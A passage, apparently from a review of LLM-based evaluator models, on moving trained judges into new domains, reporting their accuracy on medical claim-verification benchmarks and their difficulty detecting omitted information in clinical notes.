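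One drawback was that the trained models tended to produce similar outputs when sampled repeatedly. That matters less for a judge, which should give the same verdict each time it sees the same evidence. The teacher's systematic errors are a bigger problem for a judge, because they would affect the domain where the developer has no human labels for detecting them. A language model chose the winners and may have shared preferences with the teacher, which could explain part of the rise from 36% to 83%.

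### Medical evidence

Medicine is a demanding domain for a transferred judge because the subject is specialised and mistakes can harm patients. Zhao and Flanigan trained six small models on generated examples, and all six improved on PubHealth's public health claims. But the best, Mistral 7B, reached a balanced accuracy of only 52.3%, where guessing would score 33.3%. On CovidFact, which has only two labels, InternLM2.5 7B scored highest at 71.0%, but it had already scored 67.0% without training.

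None of these models is accurate enough to decide alone whether medical evidence settles a claim. The tests are also easier than real use because they supply the relevant evidence. A judge that works with a search engine would have to detect when the search had missed an important study.

Moving a judge to medical work often changes its task as well as its subject. A judge trained to check statements against a source may be able to detect an invented symptom in a clinical note but not the omission of an allergy the patient mentioned. In experiments by Fox and colleagues, judges were much worse at detecting omissions than additions, even when given the full transcript of the consultation. Training on more medical claims might not fix this, because every example would still start from a statement in the text. A developer would need examples of incomplete notes and a separate test of whether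 the judge can find what is missing.
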